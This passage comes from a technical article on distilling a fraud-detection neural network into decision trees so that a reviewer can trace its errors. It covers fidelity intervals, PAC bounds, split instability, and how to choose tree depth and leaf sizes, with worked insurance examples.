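[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.8 and n = 60, z² is 3.84, the centre of the interval is 0.782 and the margin is 0.100. The tree's fidelity on errors is therefore probably between 68% and 88%. If the insurer knew of only ten errors and the tree copied eight, the interval would run from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be of much use.

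To plan ahead, the insurer can use the simpler margin z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. A margin of ten percentage points requires at most 96 errors, and a margin of five requires at most 384. At an error rate of 6%, the insurer would need to settle about 1,600 held-out claims to find 96 errors and about 6,400 to find 384. Roughly 100 known errors is therefore a reasonable target. The 15 false alarms are far fewer than that. The tree copied six of them, and the interval for the share copied runs from 20% to 64%.

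The interval assumes that the known errors are a random sample of all the network's errors. If investigators mostly examine large claims, the estimate describes errors on large claims. If the insurer grows several trees and keeps the one that copies the most of these 60 errors, it needs to test that tree on other errors to get an unbiased estimate.

### Published figures and guarantees

Published fidelities are often too low for the bound to help. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) reports an average fidelity of 89% over six datasets, ranging from 87.6% to 91.0%. If a network errs on fewer than about 11% of inputs, a tree with 89% fidelity could disagree with it on every error.

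Wu and colleagues also had a favourable setting, because they trained their networks to be easy for a decision tree to imitate, whereas the insurer trained its network only for accuracy. Experts or a clustering program first divided the inputs into regions, such as groups of patients with different degrees of organ failure. During training, Wu and colleagues penalised each network according to how many tests a tree needed, on average, to imitate it within a region. The penalty fell mainly on the most complex regions.

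Wu and colleagues want the network to depart from the tree on a small share of inputs, so that it can handle difficult examples in ways that a tree can't. That is sensible if the goal is an accurate network and a summary of its usual behaviour. But it is a problem for the reviewer, because many of the errors she has to trace will be on difficult examples.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2025) uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to guarantee a level of fidelity instead of measuring it. The tree's fidelity is at least 1 − ε ("approximately correct") with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the sample ("probably").

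The basic argument is short. Take a bad tree, one that disagrees with the teacher on more than a share ε of inputs. The chance that it matches the teacher on all of m independently drawn inputs is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. If the algorithm could return any of |H| different trees, the chance that at least one bad tree passes is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

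m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε

Ozaki and colleagues extend the result to trees that disagree with the teacher on up to k of the sampled inputs. Their experiments set ε at 20% and δ at 10%, which guarantees at least 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. By their count of the possible trees, a tree with three tests needs 132 sampled inputs if it agrees with the teacher on all of them, and 187 if it may disagree on up to five. The printed proof of the extension omits a factor for the number of ways to choose the inputs on which they disagree, but a direct binomial calculation supports the figure of 187.

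The teachers were four language models that chose between "he" and "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, birthplace and occupation. The extracted trees mostly tested the occupation, and the most frequent rule was that a nurse is a "she". The template allows only 360 sentences, and five of the study's 16 sample sizes exceed that number. With so few possible inputs, one can compare the tree and the model on all of them.

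The theorem requires the sampled inputs to be drawn independently from the distribution that the guarantee covers. It also assumes that the teacher is equivalent to one of the trees under consideration, which is a strong assumption for a network that reads free text. Without this assumption, the calculation above would still apply to any tree that matched the whole sample, but there might be no such tree.

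For tracing errors, finding a tree that matches the network is harder than labeling enough claims. A guarantee that the two agree on 80% of claims overall doesn't ensure that they agree on any of the 6% the network gets wrong, but the insurer could ask for 99.4%. With the same count of three-test trees and δ at 10%, that takes about 4,400 claims, which the network can label in moments. The guarantee also requires the tree to match the network on all of them, and a tree with three tests almost certainly won't.

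The insurer can also get a guarantee with 11 claims instead of 132 by testing a finished tree on fresh claims. It then doesn't have to account for the other trees that the algorithm might have returned, or assume anything about the network. A tree with a fidelity below 80% has less than a 9% chance of matching the network on 11 fresh claims in a row, since 0.8^11 is 0.086.

Neither method can show that the tree and the network agree on every possible input. That would take a proof of equivalence, and there is probably no fast method that always works. Any logical formula over yes-or-no features can be turned into a network that answers "fraudulent" exactly when the formula is true. That network is equivalent to a tree with one leaf, labelled "genuine", only if no combination of features makes the formula true. A fast, general test of equivalence would therefore determine whether any given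 formula can be true, which is the standard example of a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

Vidal and Ferry point out that such worst-case hardness results don't make every instance intractable. They add that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one common class of optimisation problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. For a small network, a solver might well search a leaf for an input that the network puts in another class. But it might find one that no claimant would ever file, such as a claim for 6,000 dollars with a description that contradicts every other field, so an exact proof is more than the reviewer needs.

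### Why a second run can give a different tree

High fidelity doesn't make a tree reproducible. Suppose the insurer adds a level to its tree and has to split the large claims on newer policies. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, the test for whether the claimant was at fault has a gain 0.0005 higher than the test for whether the description mentions a witness. But this difference has a standard deviation of 0.002 across samples, so the choice between the two tests is close to random. Trees built with either test may match the network equally well but put different files beside the reviewer's claim.

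A switch near the top of the tree affects more of it, because the software chooses every test below within regions that the switch has changed. The chance of at least one switch also grows with the number of tests. A full tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests, and if each has a 95% chance of coming out the same, all of them do so in only about 20% of runs.

*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) shows how common this is. For each of eight datasets, Zhou and colleagues distilled the same random forest 100 times, drawing new artificial inputs each time. When each run used a single sample nine times the size of the training data, all 100 trees were different on five of the eight datasets. These trees agreed with the forest about as often as trees from the paper's more stable method, at around 80% or more in both cases, so checking only fidelity would not have revealed the instability.

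Making the software deterministic does not help either. Wu and colleagues found that their tree-growing program gave different trees on repeated runs because it examined a random subset of features at each test. They made training more reliable by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the program's sequence of random choices. A fixed seed would only hide the instability from the reviewer. She would get the same tree every time, but the choice between two nearly equal tests would still depend on an arbitrary number.

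### Testing whether a split would win again

Zhou and colleagues deal with near-ties between tests by generating inputs until the best test has a clear lead. They make each input by adding a little noise to a real case that reached the node, which keeps the inputs close to the real data. The teacher then labels each input.

Let D be the lead of the best test over a rival, measured as the difference between their gains on n inputs. For large n, this lead varies between samples roughly as a normal variable with variance σ²/n, and the program can estimate σ² from the sample. A second sample would have its own random error, so the difference between the two leads has variance 2σ²/n. The best test should therefore beat the rival again with probability at least 1 − α if

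D > z_α × σ × √(2/n)

where z_α is 1.28 for α = 10%. If the lead is too small, the program calculates the value it did reach, z = D/(σ × √(2/n)), and multiplies the sample size by (z_α/z)².

In the insurer's case, D is 0.0005 and σ/√n is 0.002, so z is 0.177. The witness test would be chosen in a repeat about 43% of the time. To bring this down to 10%, the program would need about 53 times as many inputs, or some 53,000. The estimate of σ is uncertain, so it usually takes a few rounds to reach the right number of inputs.

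A node usually has many candidate tests. Zhou and colleagues compare the best one with each of the others and add up the probabilities that each alternative would do better. The sum is an upper limit on the probability that any of them would. To save time, the program drops clearly inferior candidates as it samples. When two tests are almost equal, no feasible sample will show which is better, so the program stops at a maximum sample size and uses the test that is best so far.

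The results below are for the eight datasets, with at most 500,000 inputs per node and α set to 10%. Two trees count as the same only if all their features and thresholds match.

| Dataset | Different trees in 100 runs, one fixed sample per run | Different trees in 100 runs, samples enlarged as needed | Runs that gave the most common tree, samples enlarged as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
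| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The method helped on every dataset, but on half of them the most common tree still appeared in fewer than a third of the runs. Even half a million inputs were sometimes too few to determine the best split. The depression data covers 88 questions but only 836 people, and some of the best tests remained indistinguishable at the maximum number of inputs. In a simulation with five features, a maximum of one million inputs produced the same tree in all 100 runs. Fidelity in that simulation averaged about 95% at every maximum from 10,000 to one million.

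### A stopping rule for random forests

Zhou and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop splitting when the teacher is a random forest. The rule tests whether the forest's predictions within a leaf vary more than chance variation in the forest's training data would explain. If they don't, further splits would only copy noise.

The program draws ten points in the leaf and takes the forest's prediction for each. It then estimates how much these predictions would vary, and vary together, if the forest were trained on another sample. Each tree is trained on a random part of the training data, so the program can make this estimate by measuring how each prediction depends on which cases a tree received. It subtracts the mean from the ten predictions, scales the differences by the estimated variation, and compares the sum of their squares with a chi-squared distribution to get a p-value. Zhou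 and colleagues average the p-values from ten such sets of points.

They tried the rule on 500 simulated datasets in which the true signal consisted of a single split. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule allowed the first split in all but three of them and never allowed a second. It had little effect on the real data. In both case studies, the trees reached their maximum depth before the p-values became large, so the forest was still making real distinctions within the leaves. A reviewer who sees a small p-value at a leaf should not assume that the forest treats all the cases there alike.

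The insurer will have to choose the depth another way, because this rule depends on a theory of how a forest's predictions vary between training samples. Zhou and colleagues know of few comparable results for other kinds of teacher.

### Repeating each split a hundred times

KDDT aims at the same kind of stability by repetition. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, an earlier version of the work, prove that under certain conditions the best split in a sample converges on the best split for the teacher as the sample grows. There are three conditions:

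- One split is strictly better than all the others.
- The program draws its artificial inputs uniformly over the whole range of the features.
- It searches for splits greedily.

The error in the threshold then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Lu and Lee also derive an approximate 95% interval for the true threshold of a feature that ranges from a to b. If n points fall at random in this range, the chance that at least one of them lies within a distance d of the true threshold is 1 − (1 − 2d/(b − a))^n. Setting d to 3(b − a)/(2n) makes this about 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. They argue that the estimated threshold is about as close to the truth as the nearest sampled point, so the interval is

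estimated threshold ± 3(b − a)/(2n)

For claims between zero and 20,000 dollars and 1,000 sampled inputs, the margin is 30 dollars. However, the interval assumes the choice of feature is fixed, and a different feature would change the reviewer's list far more than a shift of 30 dollars.

If two splits are exactly equal, the result never settles, which Lu and Lee call split oscillation. They expect it to be rare in practice and harmless, since either split is then a reasonable choice. That holds for imitating the teacher, but in tracing, two equally good splits can place the same error among different training cases. Near-ties are a bigger practical problem than exact ties because they satisfy the first condition but may take a very large sample to resolve.

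KDDT measures stability at each node. The program draws a fresh sample and records the best split, and it does this 100 times. The first level of stability is the share of repeats in which each feature is chosen. The second is the spread of the thresholds among the repeats that chose the most common feature. The program keeps the most common feature and its most common threshold, then moves on to the next node.

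Lu and Lee tested this on a simulated function of two variables. They trained a random forest on 50 points and distilled it into a tree with nine tests. For eight of the tests, the same variable was chosen in every repeat, and for the ninth, one variable was chosen in 97% of them. The thresholds also fell within narrow ranges. But choosing between two variables is much easier than choosing among 88 survey questions, and Lu and Lee recommend uniform sampling only for fewer than about 20 continuous variables.

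The method is also slow, so they apply it only to the upper tests, which a person would read, and grow the rest of the tree in the ordinary way. The leaves at the bottom of such a tree are its least stable part, so a reviewer would do better to stop at the last test the program has checked and treat everything below it as one region.

Both groups keep the teacher fixed and vary only the inputs used to imitate it. Zhou and colleagues note that they did not examine whether a teacher trained on different data would produce a different tree. This restriction is right for the reviewer, because she has to explain an error made by the network the insurer uses.

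### Counting how often cases share a leaf with the error

Comparing whole trees is stricter than the reviewer needs. If one tree splits the amounts at 5,000 dollars and another at 5,050, they count as different, but they give her nearly the same files. Two trees may also differ only in branches that her claim never reaches. What she needs to know is whether the same training cases keep turning up beside her error, and the insurer can count that directly:

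1. Distil the network many times with the same settings, using a new sample of inputs and a new random seed each time. The network itself stays unchanged.
2. Send the misclassified claim and all 8,192 training claims down every tree.
3. For each training claim, count the trees in which it reaches the same leaf as the error.
4. Note how many of the trees also copy the error, since the others are of less use in tracing it.

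The new sample can consist of artificial inputs or of real claims drawn at random with replacement. Repeating the runs is pointless if the insurer reuses the same inputs and seed, because every count will be either zero or the full number of runs.

Suppose the insurer makes ten trees of depth three. All ten copy the error on the reviewer's claim. That claim is for $7,400 on a four-month-old policy, the claimant was not at fault, and the description mentions no witness. Every tree first tests the amount, at about $5,000, and then the age of the policy, at about a year. For the third test on the claim's path, six trees use fault and four use whether the description mentions a witness. Here are the counts for five training claims.

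| Training claim | Amount in dollars | Age of policy | Claimant at fault | Witness mentioned | Trees in which it shares the error's leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8,100 | 3 months | no | no | 10 of 10 |
| Q | 5,100 | 2 months | no | no | 8 of 10 |
| R | 6,900 | 5 months | no | yes | 6 of 10 |
| S | 7,600 | 6 months | yes | no | 4 of 10 |
| T | 7,300 | 30 months | no | no | 0 of 10 |

Claim P is in the error's leaf whichever test the tree uses. Claim Q falls outside that leaf in two trees because their amount threshold is slightly above 5,100 dollars. Whether claims R and S share the leaf depends entirely on which of the two nearly equal tests happened to be selected. Claim T differs from the error by only 100 dollars but never shares its leaf, because every tree separates old policies from new ones.

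The effect on the reviewer's workload can be large. Suppose that of the 1,024 large training claims on newer policies, 520 involve a claimant who was not at fault, 480 mention no witness, and 310 meet both conditions. A single tree that tests for fault would give her 520 files, but 210 of them would drop off the list if the next run tested for a witness instead. Apart from a few claims near the thresholds, the 310 stay on the list in every run, so she should open those first.

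Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a training claim shares the leaf. A claim that shares it in six of ten runs could have a true rate from 31% to 83%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%, and a hundred small trees take little computing time. If hardly any training claims share the leaf in most runs, the reviewer shouldn't work from any one tree's list. The insurer can try a shallower tree, which has fewer tests that could change between runs, or trace the error by another method.

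A high count shows that a claim consistently falls in the same leaf as the error, but it doesn't show that the claim contributed to the error. The count also depends on leaf size. If the insurer cut the tree back to its first test, nearly all of the 2,048 large claims would share a leaf with the error in every run, and many would have little else in common with it.

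## Choosing the depth of the tree

The number of training claims that share a leaf with the reviewer's claim depends largely on how deep the insurer lets the tree grow. A deeper tree has more leaves, with fewer training claims in each, and whether that helps the reviewer depends on her task.

To trace a single error, such as the 7,400-dollar claim, she follows one path and reads the files in one leaf, so a smaller leaf means less reading. But the insurer may instead ask her to audit the whole network by looking for bad data anywhere among the 8,192 training claims, including where nobody has noticed an error yet. She then has to open some files in every leaf, and each extra level of the tree can double the number of leaves.

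### What depth costs in each job

Suppose every test splits its claims evenly, each file takes five minutes to read, and the reviewer reads ten files per leaf in an audit.

| Depth | Leaves | Claims per leaf | Time to read one whole leaf | Readings in an audit | Time for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,024 | 85 hours | 80 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 32 | 256 | 21 hours | 320 | 27 hours |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 5 hours | 1,280 | 107 hours |
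| 10 | 1,024 | 8 | 40 minutes | 10,240 | 853 hours |

The last audit is impossible because it requires more readings than there are claims. At depth ten she would read all 8,192 files, so the tree would not reduce her reading.

A shallow tree takes little work to audit, but the audit can miss errors concentrated in a small part of a leaf. If handlers mislabelled 64 of the 1,024 claims in a leaf, a random sample of ten files would include none of the 64 about half the time. If a deeper tree put those 64 claims in a leaf of their own, the auditor would find a mislabelled claim in the first file she opened there.

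Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, describe the choice of depth as a trade-off between fidelity and complexity, which they measure by the number of nodes. That describes an audit well but not tracing, where extra depth reduces the amount of reading and, up to a point, usually improves fidelity too. Depth has other drawbacks for someone tracing an error.

A deeper tree has longer rules. A reviewer can see what the claims have in common from "over 5,000 dollars on a policy less than a year old", but a list of ten conditions may not suggest anything to her.

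Paths in a deeper tree are also less stable. If each test has a 95% chance of staying the same when the distillation is repeated, all the tests on a three-test path stay the same in 86% of runs, and all those on a ten-test path in 60%. The lower tests are probably less stable than that, because fewer inputs reach them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, measured stability by distilling their diabetes forest ten times and counting how many nodes matched between pairs of trees. When they drew 2,000 new inputs for each node, 52% of the nodes matched, and with 20,000 inputs, 67% did. With an older method, which draws inputs for the whole tree and discards those that don't reach the node, the figures were 22% and 25%. In a balanced tree, only about one in a thousand of that method's inputs would reach a node ten levels down.

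Finally, a leaf can be too small to diagnose. Suppose 5% of the recorded labels in some part of the data are wrong. A leaf with eight claims from that part has a 66% chance of containing no wrong labels. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs 59 claims, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05. For a problem that affects 10% of the claims, 29 are enough. So at depth ten she could read the whole leaf in 40 minutes and still learn very little about the quality of the data.

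### The expected number of cases per error

Real trees are rarely balanced, and the average leaf size then understates the reading. Let leaf i hold n_i of the N training claims. If errors fall in the leaves in the same proportions as the training claims do, an error lands in leaf i with probability n_i/N and gives the reviewer n_i files to read. The expected number of cases per error is therefore

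Σ (n_i/N) × n_i = Σ n_i² / N

To compare this with the average leaf size, let L be the number of leaves, m = N/L the average size and v the variance of the sizes. The sum of the squares is L × (m² + v), and N is L × m, so

cases per error = m + v/m

The variance can't be negative, so cases per error is at least the average leaf size, and equals it only when all the leaves are the same size. It is higher when sizes vary because more errors fall in larger leaves, and each of those errors means more cases to read.

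Suppose a tree has four leaves that hold 4,096, 2,048, 1,024 and 1,024 claims, an average of 2,048 per leaf. Dividing the sum of the squares, 23,068,672, by the total of 8,192 claims gives 2,816 claims per error, over a third more than the average.

By the same formula, a further test that splits a leaf into parts of a and b claims lowers the expected cases per error by 2ab/N. Halving a leaf of 1,024 claims saves 64 cases per error. Splitting it into 1,000 and 24 saves only about six, but still gives an audit one more leaf to cover.

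Errors don't usually fall in proportion to leaf size, though, so the insurer should use known errors where it can. If q_i is the share of known errors in leaf i, the expected number of cases per error is Σ q_i × n_i. The insurer's own four-leaf tree has two leaves of 1,024 large claims each and two of 3,072 small claims each, so the first formula gives 2,560 cases per error. The tree copied 48 of the 60 known errors. If 26 of these were among the large claims and 22 among the small ones, the weighted figure is (26 × 1,024 + 22 × 3,072)/48, or about 1,963, which is still four weeks of reading per error. It is lower than the first figure because the network makes more of its mistakes on large claims, where the leaves are smaller.

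Cases per error measures only the reviewer's workload. The insurer could halve it by splitting the training claims at random, but the reviewer would then lose half the relevant files along with half the irrelevant ones. A split is useful only if the network treats the claims on its two sides differently.

### Why a deeper tree can agree less on new claims

Splitting a leaf cannot lower fidelity on the inputs used to grow the tree. If both new leaves kept the old leaf's class, together they would match the classifier on as many inputs as before, and a new leaf takes a different class only if that class matches more of its inputs.

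This guarantee doesn't extend to new inputs. Suppose the network classifies 10% of the claims in some part of the data as fraudulent, with no pattern that the tree's columns could capture. A group of five such claims has only about a 0.9% chance of containing three or more that the network classifies as fraudulent, but the software examines hundreds of possible groups and picks the best. When it finds such a group, it makes the five claims a leaf labeled fraudulent, which gains at least one match with the network on the sample. But the network classifies 90% of the new claims that reach that leaf as genuine, while the tree labels them all fraudulent.

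Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, give a bound that shows how quickly the risk grows. They build shallow trees from rules written by a language model, but the bound also covers a tree that learns a teacher's labels, provided that its possible tests come from a list of K fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independently drawn inputs,

disagreement on new inputs ≤ disagreement on the sample + √(2 × [(2^d − 1) × ln K + ln(2/δ)] / n)

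For 8,192 claims, 100 possible tests and δ = 5%, the last term is 9 percentage points at depth three, 19 at depth five and 38 at depth seven. At depth ten it exceeds 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds can be loose, and the true gap is usually much smaller. But the 2^d comes from the number of tests the software chooses, and each choice is another opportunity to fit noise.

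Small drops of this kind occur in practice. In the Connect Four experiment by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary tree chosen by Gini impurity predicted 69.19% of the test positions correctly at depth seven and 67.50% at depth eight. The trees distilled from the network's scores improved at every level from six to ten. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) reports that ordinary trees allowed up to depth twenty did worse on both of its accuracy measures than those limited to depth four. Those trees learned from recorded labels, which contain mistakes. A distilled tree learns from a teacher that always gives the same answer to the same input and can label as many inputs as the insurer likes, so the tree can usually go deeper before its accuracy drops. Bastani and colleagues found that drawing new inputs at each node greatly reduced overfitting in their larger trees.

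Fidelity on errors has no such guarantee, even on the inputs used to grow the tree. If a split relabels a leaf as fraudulent, the tree may match the network on twenty more claims that the network classified correctly but stop matching it on four frauds that the network missed. Overall fidelity rises, but the reviewer can trace four fewer errors.

### Measured fidelity at different depths

Di Castro and Bertini report both fidelity and size for trees distilled from several classifiers, including a neural network, on FICO, a credit-risk dataset. A tree with two branches at every test has one more leaf than it has tests, so the leaf counts can be calculated from the node counts.

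| Maximum depth | Nodes | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 51 | 0.942 |
| 8 | 203 | 102 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 291 | 146 | 0.993 |
| 12 | 319 | 160 | 0.999 |
| 14 | 325 | 163 | 1.000 |

Two levels at the top of this table add 3.5 points of fidelity and 51 leaves, while the last two add a tenth of a point and three leaves. The fidelity figures are probably higher than they would be on new applicants. Di Castro and Bertini don't mention holding any data back, and a tree that keeps growing will eventually match the classifier on every distinct input in the tree's training data.

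The digit experiment by Liu and colleagues used separate test images. The distilled tree's accuracy rose by about 15 points between depths six and ten, but all deeper levels combined added only 1.7 more, bringing it to 88.28%. Because the network was wrong on only 0.75% of the images, the tree's fidelity (its rate of agreement with the network) can differ from its accuracy by at most 0.75 points. Even with unlimited depth, the tree therefore disagreed with the network on at least 10.9% of the images. The network's errors are so few by comparison that the tree might have copied none of them.

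Some teachers are much easier to copy. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled networks that control simple simulations. The shape of the curve depended on the task:

- For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, the network's input is just two numbers, a position and a speed. Agreement rose with every level from two to nine for ordinary trees. Soft trees peaked at depth five and then overfitted.
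- For a cart balancing a pole, the agreement of ordinary trees was flat over the same range, so the extra levels bought nothing.
- For a racing car steered from images, ordinary trees came close to perfect agreement at depth 16 on any single track. A tree for three tracks together passed 99% only at depth 20.

The racing figures are probably too high. Dahlin and colleagues set aside for testing a random tenth of the frames from a few laps that all began at the same spot. Many test frames must therefore have closely resembled training frames. An insurer would have the same problem if it tested its tree on claims from the same accidents as its training claims.

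Depth is also a poor guide to the number of leaves. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports a tree of depth 18 that chose the same action as its teacher in 78.3% of the test states. It had 100 leaves, although a tree of that depth can have up to 262,144, and a balanced tree could hold 100 leaves in seven levels. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees grown on 100,000 examples had about 1,801 leaves at depth 15 and 4,201 at depth 20. The average leaf held about 56 examples in the shallower trees and 24 in the deeper ones, but the largest leaves can't be sized from these averages. The insurer should therefore count the leaves and list their sizes instead of relying on 2^d, the maximum number of leaves at depth d.

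### How large a tree people can follow

There is little direct evidence on how deep the tree should be, and most of it concerns reading the tree, not reading the cases in it. Liu and colleagues stopped at depth ten because they considered deeper trees extremely hard to comprehend, but they didn't test this on anyone. The 2023 paper on the validity of tree explanations cites five to nine conditions as the limit of what people can understand.

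Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a 31-node tree, which has 16 leaves, and asked them questions such as which patients were at high risk. The students could skip a question if they couldn't answer it within a minute or two. They did at least as well with the trees as with the other kinds of rules tested. Di Castro and Bertini watched five experienced users explore the much larger FICO tree with software that lets them collapse branches. Two of the five spent almost an hour on it and drew many conclusions about how the features affected the classification.

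People without that training seem to find even much smaller trees awkward. The user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI systems to the public, used a tree with two levels and two features. One participant expected trouble explaining it to family members. Another wanted to see only their own position on the branch, and the paper suggests showing or highlighting just the branches that concern the user.

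That suggestion suits a reviewer who is tracing an error, because she needs to read only the path that led to that decision. This path can be much shorter than the depth of the tree.

A tree with short paths isn't always helpful. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for classifying mushrooms. The first tests only whether the mushroom has an odour, which the paper considers too little to reveal much about the network. The second has an average path length of 6.1 and shows which combinations of features lead to each class.

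Long paths can also be easier to read than they look. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) counts the distinct variables in a rule, treating each as one chunk for the reader to hold in mind. If three of the seven tests on a path concern the amount, the insurer can merge them into a single range, such as 5,000 to 9,000 dollars, leaving the reviewer with five conditions.

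These studies give some support for a tree of about 16 leaves if a reader has to understand the whole tree, and for paths of up to about nine conditions if the reader looks at one path at a time. However, none of the studies asked people to find bad records in a leaf.

### Four ways to stop the tree

A depth limit is the simplest control, but it applies equally to every branch. At the same depth, one branch may end in a leaf where the network classifies every claim as genuine, while another still contains a mix of classes. The software offers other controls that each limit something different.

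| Control | What it limits | What it leaves unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | Tests on any path | Sizes of the largest and smallest leaves |
| Minimum leaf size | The smallest leaf, and so the number of leaves | The largest leaf and the length of paths |
| Maximum number of leaves | The cost of an audit | Sizes of leaves and length of paths |
| Pruning after growth | Leaves that add little fidelity | The largest leaf |

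A minimum leaf size prevents leaves that are too small to diagnose. It also limits the number of leaves. With a minimum of 60, 8,192 claims can fill at most 136 leaves. The minimum should count only real training claims, because a leaf with 1,000 artificial inputs and three real claims is no use to the reviewer. A minimum leaf size can be combined with a depth limit. *Decision Trees for Complexity Reduction in Video Compression* (2019) describes trees with a maximum depth of five and at least 0.1% of the data in each leaf, or 100 cases out of 100,000.

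A limit on the number of leaves works best when the software always splits the leaf with the largest gain, wherever it is in the tree. This puts most of the leaves where the network makes the most distinctions.

Pruning grows a large tree first and then cuts it back. The usual version, cost-complexity pruning, looks for the smaller tree that minimises

share of disagreements + α × number of leaves

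With α = 0.0005, pruning keeps a split of one leaf into two only if it makes the tree right on at least five more of the 8,192 claims (0.05%). Growing the tree before pruning it has an advantage over stopping early, because a split that gains nothing by itself may make a very good split possible below it.

Jacobs and colleagues compared these controls on their network-attack classifier by plotting fidelity against the number of branches. The depth limit did worst. The other methods performed similarly, though the two that prune after growth did slightly better than the limit on leaves once fidelity passed 0.9. The researchers preferred their own method, which keeps a chosen number of the branches that handle the most samples, to cost-complexity pruning, because users can't tell from α how much they will have to read.

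For tracing, though, pruning removes splits that the reviewer needs. In the insurer's four-leaf tree, the split that tests small claims for fault doesn't increase the tree's agreement with the classifier. Cost-complexity pruning would therefore remove it, and the reviewer would have to read twice as much to trace any error among the small claims.

She can do both jobs by keeping both versions of the tree. Every leaf of the pruned tree is a group of leaves from the full one, so she can audit the pruned tree and move to the full tree when she finds something suspicious or needs to trace a particular error. Di Castro and Bertini's software works somewhat like this, with a slider that prunes the tree to a chosen fidelity.

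Someone tracing errors would most like to limit the size of the leaves, but none of the four controls sets a maximum. The insurer can add one by continuing to split any leaf above a certain size, as long as the best test there scores clearly higher than the others. Otherwise the choice of test would be nearly arbitrary, and so would the set of training examples in the smaller leaf.

### A procedure that starts from the reviewer's time

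The insurer can choose the depth in six steps:

1. Decide how long the reviewer can spend on one error, and divide by the time per file. This is the largest acceptable number of cases per error.
2. Decide how common a problem has to be for her to notice it, and set the minimum leaf size accordingly.
3. If she also has to audit the network, divide the readings she has time for by the number per leaf. This is the largest acceptable number of leaves.
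4. Set the fidelity on errors required, separately for each kind of error.
5. Grow trees of increasing depth from a large number of inputs labelled by the network, with the minimum leaf size in force. Measure each tree on known errors that played no part in growing it.
6. Keep the shallowest tree that meets all the requirements, and check it on other known errors and in repeat runs.

Suppose the reviewer can spend 16 hours on an error, enough to read 192 files at five minutes each. She wants to notice problems that affect 5% of the claims, so the insurer sets the minimum leaf size at 60. She has 120 hours for an audit, enough for 1,440 readings, or 144 leaves at ten readings per leaf. The minimum leaf size already keeps the tree below that limit. If all the leaves were the same size, the tree would need at least 43 to keep each error within 192 files, so the search can concentrate on depths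 around six and seven.

The insurer requires the tree to copy at least 80% of the missed frauds and at least 80% of the false alarms. Investigators have settled enough claims to identify 200 of the classifier's errors. The insurer uses 100 of them, 75 missed frauds and 25 false alarms, to compare the trees, and saves the rest. The results below are invented.

| Depth | Leaves | Cases per error | Missed frauds copied, of 75 | False alarms copied, of 25 |
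|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 730 | 68 | 12 |
| 5 | 28 | 405 | 67 | 15 |
| 6 | 47 | 238 | 66 | 18 |
| 7 | 74 | 152 | 65 | 20 |
| 8 | 96 | 121 | 64 | 20 |

Only the trees of depth seven and eight meet every requirement, and the insurer keeps the depth-seven tree. The reviewer takes just under 13 hours on average to trace an error and about 62 hours to complete an audit. The deeper trees label more leaves fraudulent, so they copy fewer of the missed frauds and more of the false alarms. An insurer that looked only at the total number of copied errors would see 80, 82, 84, 85 and 84, and might settle for depth four.

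The choice is less certain than it looks from the table. The tree copied 20 of 25 false alarms, so the true share could be anywhere from 61% to 91%. The insurer should repeat the count on the 100 errors it set aside, and if false alarms matter a lot, investigators should settle more of them.

Leaves also vary in size around the average of 152 files. The reviewer can't read a leaf of 500 files in 16 hours, but she can read a random sample of 59 in about five. That sample has at least a 95% chance of including a case of any problem that affects 5% of the leaf. It may well miss a single mislabelled claim, though. To find one, she should start with the claims that land in the same leaf as the error in most repeat runs.

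### When no depth meets the requirements

If every tree that copies enough errors has leaves that are too large, the reviewer can sample from those leaves in the same way, or the insurer can give her more time. A lower minimum leaf size would give her less to read, but she would no longer be able to notice rarer problems.

The choice is harder when no tree copies enough of the network's errors. Once fidelity on held-out claims has stopped rising, more depth won't help, and the insurer has to find out what is limiting fidelity. If the tree matches the network much better on the inputs used to grow it than on new ones, it needs more inputs labelled by the network. If it does badly on both, its columns may lack information that the network gets from the free text. The insurer can look through the claims on which the two disagree for words or phrases to add as columns.

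The tree may also match the network poorly because it was grown greedily. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers that search for an optimal tree within a fixed depth can use the network's outputs in place of the recorded labels. An optimal tree of depth five may match the network as closely as a greedy one of depth seven. If even the optimal tree falls short on the inputs it was fitted to, the insurer knows that no tree of that depth using those columns can match the network well enough on those inputs. The solver can also fit chance patterns, so the insurer still needs to check a good result on new claims.

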